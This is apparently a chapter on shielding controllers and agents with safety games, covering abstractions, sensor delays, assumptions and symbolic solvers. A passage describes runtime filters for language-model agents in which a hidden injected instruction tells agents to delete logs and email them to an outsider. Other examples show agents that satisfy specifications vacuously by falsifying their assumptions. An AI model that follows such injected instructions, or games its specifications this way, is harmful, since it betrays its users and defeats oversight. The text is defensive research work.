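### Least restrictive for which environment?

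The theorem shows that $a$ is dangerous in some MDP that the abstraction covers, though perhaps not in the real one. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore claim only that their shield interferes least among shields that enforce the rule in every MDP the abstraction covers. A shield built for a single known MDP could often allow more actions.

Suppose the pipes in one house never let out more than one litre in any two consecutive seconds. The tank can then lose at most two litres in three seconds, so closing the valve at level 3 leaves at least one litre by the time the agent can open it again. The shield still blocks this action because the abstraction allows a litre to flow out every second.

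The shield does not learn from experience either. Suppose that the valve has been closed for 100 seconds and the level has never fallen twice in a row. In $\mathcal{M}'$, the probability of this is less than one in a billion, so a statistician would reject that process. But the theorem only requires that the observations be possible in $\mathcal{M}'$. To make the shield allow more, engineers have to change the abstraction, for example by adding the limit on the outflow.

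Minimal interference also depends on the labels. Someone watching the tank might see that every tap in the house is closed, but $\mathcal{M}'$ only has to agree with the labels, which may not record this. As with coarse cells, a shield with less information may have to block more actions.

A minimally interfering shield can still brake for dangers that never arise. Cano Córdoba and colleagues observed such unnecessary interventions in a driving simulator. Their model of two cars approaching an intersection deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power, and the shield had to prevent a collision however the other car accelerated or braked. They report that the worst case often did not occur, and that the shield switched on and off several times within a single run, especially with longer delays. No collisions occurred in any of the cases they tested.

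### Few blocked actions can cost a lot of reward

Minimal interference is defined by the set of actions a shield allows, not by their value to the agent. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for reaching its goal, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$. It can reach the goal in 5 steps by a bridge or in 60 by a road. In the model, the bridge may be icy, and the robot could slide into the water. The shield therefore blocks only the action of driving onto the bridge. If the bridge is never icy in reality, the shield reduces the best possible return from $0.95^5 \approx 0.77$ to $0.95^{60} \approx 0.05$.

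If a corridor five cells long replaces the bridge and the robot must never touch the walls, the shield blocks left and right turns in each cell, ten actions in total. The best return stays at 0.77 because the fastest route goes straight ahead.

Because $\sigma_W$ is maximally permissive, it allows every policy that is safe for the whole abstraction. No other shield with the same safety guarantee can therefore allow a higher best return. The agent may need to see the shield's state to follow the best policy, since the allowed actions can depend on it. Maximal permissiveness does not guarantee that the agent learns quickly or finds the best policy.

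$\sigma_W$ also does not rank the actions it allows. A shield that replaces unsafe actions has to choose a replacement, and a poor choice can lead to another intervention soon afterwards. Cano Córdoba and colleagues choose replacements that maximize, on average, the length of the shortest path from the next state to an unsafe state. A later section covers shields without an environment model, whose interference is instead measured by how far they deviate from the controller's output.

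## What correctness relative to the abstraction guarantees

A shield's guarantee covers a real process only if the process behaves as the abstraction allows, the labels are right, the automaton expresses the intended rule, and play starts in the winning region.

### The theorem and its proof

Let $s_t$ be the real state at step $t$ and $g_t = (q_t, q_{M,t})$ the state of the shield. The shield reads a label $l_t$, offers the actions in $\sigma_W(g_t, l_t)$, and moves to $g_{t+1} = \delta_G(g_t, l_t, a_t)$ once the agent has chosen $a_t$ from them. The theorem has four premises, besides the obvious one that the real system carries out only the actions the agent chooses this way:

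1. The abstraction is sound, so no run of the real process takes it out of $F_M$.
2. The labels are correct and arrive on time, so $l_t = f(s_t)$.
3. The safety automaton enters its error state on exactly the bad prefixes of the rule that the engineers intended.
4. The initial state $g_0$ lies in $W$.

Then no finite part of the trace is a bad prefix, and the shield offers at least one action at every step.

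Play starts in $W$ by premise 4. The previous section showed that $\sigma_W$ then never returns an empty set and never lets the play leave $W$, so $g_t \in W$ for every $t$. Since $W \subseteq F_G$, at each step either $q_t$ is safe or $q_{M,t}$ is outside $F_M$. Premises 1 and 2 rule out the second case, so the safety automaton never enters its error state. By premise 3, no prefix is bad.

The guarantee holds even if the agent tries to break the rule. The strategy does not have to be maximally permissive, because *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) derives a correct preemptive shield from any winning strategy of a safety game.

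Alshiekh and colleagues show that the system cannot break the safety rule until the observations contradict the abstraction, so any errors in it about situations that have not come up have done no harm so far. But the contradiction and the violation can happen in the same step, for instance if the water level in the tank jumps from 50 to 100 litres in a second.

Whether the shield can offer an action depends only on premise 4, because every state in $W$ has a suitable action for every label, including impossible ones.

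### A missing transition

The railway crossing model violates premise 1 because it leaves out the trains. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, measured the effect of a similar gap. They studied language-model agents that act by calling software tools in a small simulated file system. The abstract state recorded whether the agent was in the protected directory, whether it had write permission and confirmation, and whether it had issued a destructive call.

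The model came from 4,000 logged episodes of a competent agent that never did anything harmful. One filter assigned a probability of zero to every outcome that did not appear in these logs. It allowed every action and certified a risk of zero, but an adversarial controller acting through this filter still caused harm in all 200 repetitions of the experiment.

A second filter assumed that an untried action could have any outcome on a predefined list. It stopped the adversary and forbade only 4.2% of state-action pairs. Baheri and Wei note that the guarantee fails if the list omits a possible outcome, but that adding outcomes is always safe.

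### A misclassified object

Suppose the model of the railway crossing does include trains, and the shield relies on a camera to detect them. If the camera misses one train in a thousand and the robot tries to cross each time a train is coming, the shield will let it cross in front of about one train in a thousand. The theorem still holds for the trace of reported labels, in which the robot only crosses a clear track, so that trace doesn't reveal the error before a collision.

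One remedy is for the sensor to report every label that fits its data, and for the shield to allow only actions that are safe for all of them. The shield then has to track several possible game states at once, as it does when its observations arrive late.

### A late observation

If the valve in the 100-litre tank is already open, the agent may keep it open at levels up to 97 litres. If readings arrive $\delta$ seconds late, the level may already have risen by another $2\delta$ litres, so the limit for the last reading falls to $97 - 2\delta$, or 91 for a three-second delay. A delay does no harm on the cliff road because only the car moves, so the shield can calculate its current speed and distance from an old reading and the actions taken since.

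Cano Córdoba and colleagues build the delay into the game by having the shield store the queue of $\delta$ actions whose effects it has not yet observed. The shield cannot just check that an action is safe in every possible current state, because the next decision will also rely on old data. A delay can therefore turn a winning state into a losing one.

The queue makes the game much larger. In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' model of an intersection, each of two cars has 51 possible distances and 21 possible speeds, which gives about 1.15 million states. With three actions and a delay of three steps, each state has 27 possible queues, for a total of about 31 million combinations. They avoid most of this growth by solving the game without a delay first, then with a delay of one step, and so on, deleting the lost states each time. This is sound because a state that is lost under one delay is also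 lost under every longer one. In the worst case, the running time still grows as $O(|S|^\delta)$. Synthesis for the intersection took 13, 48 and 167 seconds with delays of one, two and three half-second steps.

They measured the effect on performance in a grid world, where a robot collects treasures while a child chases it and the shield has to prevent collisions. The figures are averages over 100 runs of 2,000 steps:

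| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasures collected | 42.5 | 34.3 | 31.5 | 26.8 |
| Shield interventions | 90.9 | 107.5 | 114.1 | 122.0 |

With a three-step delay, the robot collected 37% fewer treasures because the shield kept it further from the child's last known position. Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tried replacing unsafe actions with ones that lead to states from which the agent can win under the longest possible delay. This reduced interventions to 85.0 without a delay but made no difference with a three-step delay.

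The delay $\delta$ is also an assumption. If the shield is built for inputs that are at most three steps late and one arrives four steps late, premise 2 fails again.

### A wrong specification

In the crosswalk experiment of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, let $v$ be the car's speed in metres per second, and let $p_{car}$ and $p_{ped}$ be the distances of the car and a pedestrian from the crosswalk in metres. A state is unsafe if

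$$v > 2 \;\land\; |p_{car} - p_{ped}| < 5 \;\land\; p_{ped} < p_{car}.$$

A car that rolls into a pedestrian at 2 m/s does not break this rule. The limit may be a sensible compromise, since a car that had to stop for every nearby pedestrian might never get through. But the proof covers only the formula, so it does not show that the car never hits a pedestrian.

This kind of error is harder to detect than a missing transition. The process can conform to the abstraction forever, and the shield can work as designed, while the system does what the engineers wanted to prevent.

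### After the abstraction is contradicted

In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins once the environment produces a label that the abstraction rules out. Every action then leads to the paradise state, which belongs to $W$, so the shield immediately offers every action. The play never leaves the paradise state, so the shield offers every action from then on. A post-posed shield likewise passes on whatever action the agent chooses.

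A single faulty sensor reading can end the shield's protection. Suppose the tank contains 3 litres, the valve has been closed for a while, and the sensor reads 30 for one second. The water level cannot rise with the valve closed, so this reading sends the shield into the paradise state. The sensor then recovers and reports 3, 2 and 1 litres, but the shield no longer makes the agent open the valve, so the tank can run dry.

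Engineers can change this behaviour without weakening the theorem, because no run that satisfies the theorem's premises reaches the paradise state. The shield already tracks the abstraction as part of its own state, so it can raise an alarm as soon as it observes a label that the abstraction rules out. The alarm detects only contradictions that appear in the labels. In the railway crossing example, where the model has no trains, the alarm would sound only at the collision, which is the first label the model rules out.

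After an alarm, the shield can restart the game from the latest label if the label and the valve's history determine the game state, as they do in the tank. If the new state is in $W$, the shield can continue, although the contradiction is a reason to doubt the model. If it is outside $W$, Könighofer and colleagues recommend having a fallback, such as braking or landing, or allowing only the safest available action. In a game without probabilities, the safest action could be the one that delays a forced violation the longest.

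A fallback has no guarantee of its own, and may have to break one rule to keep another. If the tank is at 98 litres and the valve has been open for one second, the agent can either risk an overflow or close the valve early and wear it out. Most engineers would close the valve, but the safety automaton treats both violations alike, so they have to specify this preference separately. Baheri and Wei build a fallback into their model from the start. Their filter always allows an action that stops the agent and hands control to a human, which works for a file system but not for an aircraft in flight.

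If a shield looks up the current cell at each step and has no paradise state, the system can reach a cell for which the shield has no action. This happened occasionally in the crosswalk experiment because of rounding in the discrete model, but the simulated car never broke its rule.

### Proved and statistical safety

Brorholt and colleagues (2023) give up premise 1 to save computing time. For each cell and action, their program simulates one time step from $n$ evenly spaced starting values per dimension and records the cells that the simulations reach. The simulations can miss transitions, so Brorholt and colleagues say that hard safety guarantees are "out of reach".

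They tested their shields instead. An agent chose actions at random behind the shield for a million episodes. They used a random agent because a trained one might have learned to avoid danger, and would then rarely test the shield. For the bouncing ball, on a grid of 900,000 cells, they found an unsafe run with $n = 2$ but none with $n = 4$, 8 or 16. The 99% confidence intervals for the probability of a safe episode have lower bounds of 99.9999% for the ball and 99.9995% for three other systems. A million episodes without a violation support about the 99.9995% bound, which is a risk of at most five in a million per episode. The 99.9999% bound would require several million episodes.

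Another of the systems is a voltage converter whose output must stay within half a volt of 15 volts. On a grid of 310,000 cells, simulations with $n = 2$ produced a shield that passed the test. With $n = 3$ or 4, the program found more transitions, and the initial state was no longer winning. Those transitions are real, so a sound abstraction on the same grid would have had no shield. The shield with $n = 2$ existed only because its model was incomplete, yet no violation occurred. The coarse cells had probably added so much spurious behaviour that the missing transitions had little effect on safety.

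Because these shields look up the current cell at each step, they tolerate missing transitions unless one leads to a lost cell. In another experiment, simulations with $n = 3$ predicted more than 99% of the ball's random steps for cells of width 1 or less. Even if the model missed only one step in a thousand, a ball game with ten decisions per second would contradict it about every 100 seconds, so a shield with a paradise state would soon stop blocking anything.

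The test measures how often a random agent reaches dangerous states, but another agent might reach them far more often. The test also uses the same simulator as the abstraction, so it cannot detect differences between the simulator and reality.

Baheri and Wei remove the first limit with a certificate that covers every agent. They estimate the probability of each outcome from logs, surround each estimate with a margin of error, and calculate the worst risk that any permitted sequence of actions could cause within these margins. If this risk is at most $\varepsilon$ over $T$ steps, then

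$$\Pr_{\text{logs}}\Big[\, \sup_{\pi} \Pr(\text{unsafe within } T \text{ steps under } \pi) \leq \varepsilon \,\Big] \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all agents that respect the filter and $\alpha$ is the chance of misleading logs. They checked this in a small grid world where they could calculate the true risk. In 100 sets of 12,000 logged episodes each, the true worst-case risk never exceeded the certified one. It averaged 0.008, compared with a certified 0.074 and a permitted 0.10.

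| | What it establishes | Which agents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety game on a sound abstraction | no violation, ever | all | complete transitions, correct labels |
| Certificate of Baheri and Wei | risk at most $\varepsilon$ within $T$ steps, with confidence $1 - \alpha$ | all | complete list of outcomes, abstract state contains all relevant history |
| Test of Brorholt and colleagues | risk of at most about five in a million per episode, with 99% confidence | the random agent tested | accurate simulator |

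Data can show that an assumption in the second row is false. When Baheri and Wei removed the agent's confirmation from the abstract state, a statistical test on the logs showed that earlier events now affected outcomes in 4 of 7 testable state-action pairs. But they stress that passing the test does not prove that the abstract state is adequate.

### World models for open-ended settings

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a way to provide guarantees of this kind for AI systems that act in the world at large. The approach requires a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves that the AI system satisfies the specification in the model.

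The main difficulty is the world model. Engineers can list what can happen in a water tank because physics limits it, but nobody can list all the ways people might react to an agent's emails. A model that leaves out some reactions has the same flaw as the railway crossing model without trains, and one that allows every reaction may leave the agent no safe action. However, designers can choose a rule that needs little knowledge of the world.

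Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, take this route by building a two-player game for language-model agents. The rules come from written procedures, such as a company's instructions to check the distance before booking any travel and not to book flights under 500 km. A language model translates the rules into temporal logic, and a program turns the formulas into a finite graph. The agent picks a tool call, the environment picks its result, and each position in the graph records which requirements remain. The shield blocks calls that make a violation unavoidable. The game also requires the agent to complete the booking, so it goes beyond safety.

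This game needs only a very small model of the environment. A distance check returns less than 500 km or at least 500 km, a booking succeeds or fails, and the environment may choose any of these results. That makes premise 1 easy to satisfy, but premises 2 and 3 now depend on language models. One model labels free-text tool outputs, while others write the formulas and compare them with example traces. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling model adds variability and that agreement on these traces does not prove that the formulas capture every requirement.

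The experiments measured the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five attempts. On airline tasks, the shield raised this share from 34% to 61% for GPT-5.4 mini. On retail tasks, it raised the share only from 23% to 26% for Claude Haiku 4.5. An agent can also fail by not finishing its task, so these figures do not measure how many violations got past the shield.

Baheri and Wei counted violations in their file system by running seven controllers, six of them based on language models, for 150 episodes each. In some episodes, a hidden instruction told the agent to delete the production logs and email them to an outsider. Without the filter, the worst controller caused harm in 84.7% of its episodes. With the filter, none of the 1,050 episodes ended in harm, so the average rate of harm is at most 0.29% with 95% confidence. But Baheri and Wei designed this environment themselves and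 knew every way to cause harm in it.

Both works keep the model manageable by covering only tool calls that have few relevant results. Anand and colleagues point out that their shield cannot check what an agent writes in natural language, so it is unsuitable for tasks that involve talking to people. Neither work shows that an adequate model is possible for those tasks.

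## The adversarial environment and the price of worst-case safety

In a safety game, the environment tries to break the safety rule. Engineers turn a Markov decision process into such a game by keeping every outcome that has a positive probability and discarding the probabilities, so a gust that occurs once in a million steps counts as much as one that occurs every other step.

The opponent in the game represents everything the environment might do, because a strategy that is safe against the worst sequence of moves is also safe against every other sequence. Treating the wind as an opponent therefore doesn't require believing that it is hostile.

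### Why engineers assume the worst

Könighofer and colleagues point out that engineers may not have enough data to estimate probabilities, whereas the game needs only a list of possible outcomes. The guarantee also holds if the probabilities change, or if someone in the environment adapts to the agent. Solving the game can prove that every attacker would fail. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026), a study of computer network defence, notes that success against one kind of attacker cannot prove this.

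The risk from rare events also accumulates over time. If a controller acts ten times a second, an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step happens about once every 28 hours. Given unlimited time, it is certain to happen, so a shield that limits the total risk over an infinite run is almost as cautious as one that allows no risk.

Worst-case reasoning barely reduced the agent's performance in a two-drone demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, where the shield's model assumed that the second drone was trying to collide with the first. The agent received a reward for delivering a package, a penalty for each collision, and a small penalty for each step. Over five training runs of about 120,000 steps, the shielded agent had no collisions, while the unshielded agent reached a similar reward only after many collisions. Avoiding the second drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield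 handled it from the start.

### A 5% wind

The drawback of worst-case safety was greater in the demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues with buildings and a 5% chance of a gust at each step. Each cell had its own wind direction. The shields blocked an action if the probability of a crash within 20 steps would exceed a threshold $\varepsilon$ even with the most careful flying afterwards. With $\varepsilon = 0$, this amounts to a 20-round safety game.

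| Shield | Route the agent learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | shortest, through the narrowest gap | relatively high risk of a crash |
| $\varepsilon = 0.05$ or $0.03$ | between the buildings, slightly further from the walls | fastest learning, highest rewards |
| $\varepsilon = 0$ | longest, all the way around a building | fewest violations, lower final reward |

A simplified calculation shows why the zero threshold is so restrictive. Suppose the wind always blows towards one wall, and a gust moves the drone one cell closer to it whatever the drone tries to do. If the drone is $k$ gusts away from hitting the wall and steers away from it, its probability of crashing is about $(0.05/0.95)^k$, which is 5.3% for $k = 1$, 0.28% for $k = 2$ and 0.015% for $k = 3$. Both positive thresholds therefore stop the drone from flying right next to the wall but allow it to fly one cell further out.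 The zero threshold rules out every position within 20 gusts of the wall, because 20 gusts in a row have a nonzero probability of about $10^{-26}$.

The main alternative to worst-case safety is a shield that accepts a bounded risk. However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no such shield can both guarantee its risk limit and allow every policy that stays within that limit.

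### When nothing is safe

Worst-case reasoning sometimes leaves the agent nothing useful to do. Suppose the brakes of the car on the cliff road fail once in a million uses, and a failed brake leaves the speed unchanged. In the game, the brakes can fail every time, so a moving car can't be guaranteed to stop before the cliff, however far away it is. A shield exists only for a parked car, and it never lets the car set off. Engineers could leave brake failures out of the model, but then the guarantee would not cover those failures. Könighofer and colleagues describe the same dilemma for sensors and actuators in general.

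In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008), Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann report that they wrote several unrealizable specifications while formalizing hardware designs. In one, the system had to grant every request eventually, but never directly after a "cancel" signal. An environment that cancels at every step makes this impossible.

The answer "unrealizable" also does not show how close a system is to working. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers et al., 2014) gives the example of a flight control system that can guarantee its service for up to 100 planes. It might handle many more if they do not all declare an emergency at once, but synthesis considers only the worst case and returns no controller. The paper also describes a method in which the controller runs without a full guarantee and compares the environment's moves with the environment's winning strategy.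 The controller calls a human operator only if they match, several steps before a violation could happen.

### Writing down what the environment will not do

A more common remedy is to exclude some of the environment's moves by an explicit assumption. The objective becomes

$$\mathit{Assumption} \rightarrow \mathit{Guarantee}.$$

The agent fails only if the assumption holds and the guarantee does not. The product game already has this form, with the abstraction as its assumption. Writing the assumption as a formula makes it easier to read and to check on its own.

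Many assumptions set a bound. The model of the drone in the southwest wind bounds the gusts, since a drone that heads north can end up only to the north or northeast:

$$G\big(\mathit{north} \rightarrow X(\mathit{arrived\_N} \lor \mathit{arrived\_NE})\big).$$

A bound on speed has the form $|p_{t+1} - p_t| \leq u$, where $p_t$ is another vehicle's position at step $t$. Suppose the delivery robot needs three steps to cross the railway line and can see 50 cells along the track. If trains move at most $u$ cells per step, the robot can safely start to cross when the nearest train is more than $3u$ cells away. Without a bound, no distance would be enough. The threshold is 30 cells for $u = 10$ and 60 cells for $u = 20$. Since the robot can't see 60 cells, crossing is never safe when $u = 20$.

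Removing environment moves never shrinks the winning region, because an environment vertex is lost only if one of its edges leads to a lost vertex. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove this and measure the effect in a model of a five-computer network. An attacker can spread from one computer to the next or knock infected ones offline, and a defender can isolate and repair them. The database and its backup must never both be infected or offline, and at least three computers must stay in operation.

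| Attacker's limit | Winning states, out of 50,000 | Average share of defender's actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 20,526 | 46% |
| at most two attempts to knock a computer offline | 23,730 | 72% |

A shield exists in both cases, but the one against the unlimited attacker blocks over a third of the options the other allows.

However, the size of the winning region is a poor predictor of how well the defender does. Hsain and Almuhammadi also compared a densely connected network with one from which they had removed a forgotten VPN link. The winning regions were almost the same size, at 23,310 and 23,858 states. But when an attacker and a defender both learned by trial and error with the shield in place, on average 23% of the computers stayed clean in the dense network, compared with 81% in the other.

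### Computing the weakest assumption

An assumption can easily be too strong. "The environment never cancels" makes the specification with the cancel signal realizable, but the system can then ignore that signal altogether. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore look for an assumption that rules out as little as possible. For safety rules, their algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the set $C$ of states from which the agent and the environment could keep the play safe forever if they cooperated.
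2. List all environment edges that lead from $C$ to a state outside it.
3. Assume that the environment never takes any of these edges.

Under this assumption, the environment never takes an edge out of $C$. The agent therefore wins from every state in $C$, since each of its vertices there has an edge that stays in $C$. The assumption must forbid every environment edge that leaves $C$, because after such a move even a cooperative environment could not prevent a violation. The assumption can be computed in polynomial time.

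Suppose a server must grant each request at the next step but must never grant at two steps in a row. If a request arrives during a grant, the server cannot meet both requirements. The algorithm finds the natural assumption that no request arrives during a grant, which applies only until the server violates either requirement.

For the 7-litre water tank, which has no shield, the same algorithm gives a useless answer. The level can always stay the same for a step, so every state in which the rule has not yet been broken belongs to $C$. The forbidden edges are exactly those that empty the tank or make it overflow. The "weakest assumption" is therefore that the tank never runs dry or overflows, whatever the agent does with the valve. Assuming that the inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second excludes more behaviour, but engineers can check it with a flow meter, and the agent still has to operate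 the valve carefully.

Without the requirement that an assumption forbid only fatal moves, there may be no single weakest assumption. For example, a robot must leave a flooding island by one of two bridges and cannot tell which will hold. Assuming that the left bridge will hold is enough, and so is assuming that the right one will. The weaker assumption that at least one will hold is not enough, because the robot does not know which to take. Chatterjee and colleagues prove this with a similar example in temporal logic. They also show that finding a smallest assumption is NP-hard when the guarantee requires something to happen eventually.

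### How an agent can make the assumption fail

A specification written as an implication is also satisfied when its assumption is false. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a vacuum robot that must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot can satisfy this specification by parking in front of a door so that the door can never open.

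The same thing can happen with a safety rule. A car is in a narrow lane, and a pedestrian stands at the end with her back to a wall. Let $d$ be the distance between them in cells, so that $d = 0$ is a collision. At each step the car stops or advances by one cell, and then the pedestrian stays put or moves one cell towards the car. The guarantee is that $d$ never reaches 0. The engineers expect pedestrians to keep their distance from cars, so they write the assumption $G(d \geq 2)$.

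The car starts at $d = 3$ and advances twice. The pedestrian has not moved, but the assumption is now false. The implication is therefore true whatever happens next, so a shield built from it lets the car advance again and hit her.

As a partial safeguard, the product game's convention is that the agent loses if it breaks the rule before the environment contradicts the abstraction. Bloem and colleagues explain that games for GR(1), a widely used fragment of LTL, treat safety assumptions and guarantees the same way. This stops an agent from breaking its guarantee now because it can make the assumption fail later, but it does not stop an agent that makes the assumption fail first, as the car does.

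Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require that the environment be able to satisfy the assumption whatever the agent does. Engineers can test this by solving the game with the roles swapped, so that the environment tries to keep the assumption true and the agent tries to make it false. The cornered pedestrian loses this game, so $G(d \geq 2)$ fails the test. The assumption that she never steps into the car's cell passes the test, because she can stand still. For arbitrary LTL formulas, the test is 2EXPTIME-complete, according to *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018). If the assumption is already a safety automaton, the test is a safety game.

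Passing the test at the start of play is not always enough. Suppose the pedestrian begins next to a side exit. She can win the swapped game by leaving, so $G(d \geq 2)$ now passes. But if she walks on to the dead end instead, the car can corner her as before. Hsain and Almuhammadi rule this out with a stricter condition, that no agent action may break the assumption in any state. Krishna and colleagues instead keep the assumption and restrict the agent to "graceful" strategies, an idea from earlier work, which always leave the environment a way to meet its assumptions.

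The three approaches allow the car different actions:

| $d$ | Plain implication with $G(d \geq 2)$ | Graceful strategy with $G(d \geq 2)$ | Assumption only about her own steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | advance, stop | advance, stop | advance, stop |
| 2 | advance, stop | stop | advance, stop |
| 1 | advance, stop | advance, stop, if she stepped forward | stop |

The graceful car never corners her, but if she steps towards it at $d = 2$, she has broken the assumption herself and the car may hit her. She is protected at $d = 1$ only in the last column, because the assumption there excludes just the one thing the car cannot prevent.

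### When the environment breaks the assumption

Even a well-chosen assumption can turn out to be false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water has been high and must be off after a sensor has detected methane, which it could ignite. The engineers assume that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the guarantees contradict each other and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

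Their system checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, the system pauses the agent, and a learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. A synthesis tool then tests whether the guarantees are still achievable. If they are not, the program weakens the guarantees as well and computes a new shield. The repaired rules are still readable formulas, so engineers can see what the system has weakened. But for the pump, the choice is between a flood and an explosion, and engineers have to specify which is worse, as with the fallback for the water tank.

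Krishna and colleagues go further and drop the assumption that the environment is hostile. A hostile door would open while the vacuum robot is far away and close whenever it approached, making the task impossible, but no real door behaves this way. They assume instead that the robot's movements do not affect which doors keep opening, as long as it does not block any. Their method computes a strategy in advance for every possible set of working doors, then gradually shifts towards the strategy that fits its observations. In their tests it found the right set within a few hundred steps. A robot that has to clean rooms forever can tolerate that delay, but a shield cannot learn its assumptions this way if one wrong guess may cause a crash.

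## Symbolic algorithms and tools for large state spaces

The attractor algorithm checks each edge of the game graph once, but a game whose state consists of $n$ yes-or-no variables can have $2^n$ states. With 20 variables that is about a million states, which a laptop can process in seconds. With 40 variables it is about a trillion. Even with one edge per state and 100 million edges checked per second, the algorithm would take about three hours, and storing one byte per state would take a terabyte. At the same rate, 60 variables would take about 365 years.

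### Games described by circuits

Engineers usually describe such a graph with a program or a circuit instead of writing it out. The program or circuit takes the bits of the current state, the label and the action, and computes the bits of the next state. A circuit of a few hundred logic gates can describe a game with a trillion states.

Deciding who wins a safety game on an explicit graph takes linear time, but the problem is P-complete and so probably hard to speed up with parallel processors. If the graph is given as a circuit, the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time on some circuits. This lower bound does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP.

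The bound is for the worst case. Symbolic algorithms are designed to do better on typical games by working with formulas that describe whole sets of states. This works if the sets that come up during the computation have short descriptions.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents a set of states as a flowchart. Each node tests one variable and has one outgoing edge for 0 and one for 1, and every path ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". The standard form, which Randal Bryant introduced in 1986, tests the variables in the same order on every path, merges identical parts of the diagram, and omits tests that make no difference. The set of all states with $x_1 = 0$ then needs only one test, even if it contains half a trillion states.

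The order of the variables can greatly affect the size of the diagram. Suppose a robot and a child each occupy one of 65,536 cells, and 16 bits encode each position. There are 4.3 billion pairs of positions, and a collision is a pair in which both positions are equal. If the diagram tests the first bit of each position, then the second bit of each, and so on, it needs 50 nodes, including the two end nodes. If it tests all the robot's bits first, it needs a separate branch for each of the robot's positions, and the total is 196,607 nodes. BDD programs therefore often reorder the variables as they run. For some functions, such as the middle bit of the product of two $n$-bit numbers, the number of nodes is exponential in $n$ for every order.

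For a fixed order, each set has exactly one diagram in this form. A program can therefore tell immediately whether the last round of a fixpoint computation changed anything.

### The controllable-predecessor step as a formula

The safety automaton for the bomb rule has four states, so two bits $x_1x_2$ can encode them: 00 for $q_0$, 01 for $q_1$, 10 for $q_2$ and 11 for $q_{err}$. To turn the automaton into a small game, let the robot choose between heading for clear ground ($a = 1$) and heading for a bomb ($a = 0$). The environment then decides whether the wheels slip ($e = 1$), which keeps a robot that is on a bomb where it is. On clear ground the wheels never slip. The robot is on a bomb at the next step if

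$$b = \neg a \lor \big(e \land (x_1 \lor x_2)\big),$$

and the bits of the next state are

$$x_1' = b \land (x_1 \lor x_2), \qquad x_2' = b \land \neg x_2.$$

These formulas are wrong for $q_{err}$, which the automaton never leaves, but this does no harm because every round of the computation excludes $q_{err}$ anyway. Since the agent moves first here, the controllable predecessors of a set $X$ are

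$$\mathrm{CPre}(X)(x_1, x_2) = \exists a\, \forall e\; X(x_1', x_2').$$

Over bits, both quantifiers are shorthand for ordinary Boolean operations:

$$\exists a\, \varphi = \varphi[a{=}0] \lor \varphi[a{=}1], \qquad \forall e\, \varphi = \varphi[e{=}0] \land \varphi[e{=}1].$$

The computation starts with the safe states, $X_0 = \neg(x_1 \land x_2)$. Substituting the next state into this formula gives $\neg(b \land x_1 \land \neg x_2)$. If $x_1 = 1$ and the wheels slip, $b$ is true whatever the robot does, so applying the quantifiers gives $\neg(x_1 \land \neg x_2)$. Intersecting this with $X_0$ gives $X_1 = \neg x_1$. The next round repeats these steps with $X_1$.

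| Round | Formula | States | Tests in the BDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_0$ | $\neg(x_1 \land x_2)$ | $q_0, q_1, q_2$ | 2 |
| $X_1$ | $\neg x_1$ | $q_0, q_1$ | 1 |
| $X_2 = X_3$ | $\neg x_1 \land \neg x_2$ | $q_0$ | 2 |

The safe actions come from one more formula, $W(x_1, x_2) \land \forall e\, W(x_1', x_2')$, which simplifies to $\neg x_1 \land \neg x_2 \land a$. The shield never lets the robot drive onto a bomb, because its wheels might keep slipping until it breaks the rule.

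With 40 variables, the program performs the same operations on larger diagrams. It never lists the states, so the running time depends on the sizes of the diagrams and the number of rounds.

### Using satisfiability solvers instead

A satisfiability (SAT) solver takes a Boolean formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. A SAT-based algorithm can compute the winning region by removing lost states a batch at a time:

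1. Let $X$ be the formula for the safe states.
2. Search for a state in $X$ from which no action is certain to keep the play in $X$. If there is none, $X$ is the winning region.
3. Otherwise, drop as many of the state's bit values as possible, as long as every state that matches the remaining ones is also unsafe or lost. Exclude all these states from $X$ and return to step 2.

In the bomb game, the solver first finds $q_2$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. The only other state with $x_1 = 1$ is $q_{err}$, so the solver can drop the value of $x_2$ and add the condition $\neg x_1$. It then finds $q_1$ and adds $\neg x_2$. The "no action" condition in step 2 is a problem for an ordinary SAT solver, which can only search for values that exist. Tools therefore use solvers for formulas with quantifiers, or use one SAT solver to find a candidate state and environment move and another to search for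 a reply.

Each approach handles some games badly. If the winning region consists of the states with an even number of 1s among 20 bits, a BDD needs 39 tests, but the SAT-based algorithm must add 524,288 conditions. If the game's circuit multiplies two numbers, the BDD for its next state is exponentially large, whereas a SAT solver needs only a few conditions per gate.

The reactive synthesis competition (SYNTCOMP) began in 2014 with safety games described by circuits. In its early years, BDD-based tools such as Simple BDD Solver and AbsSynthe generally solved the most games. The SAT-based tool Demiurge solved fewer, but it solved some that the BDD-based tools could not. Because the two approaches tended to fail on different games, one version of TermiteSAT, a later entrant, ran a SAT-based method and a BDD-based solver in parallel.

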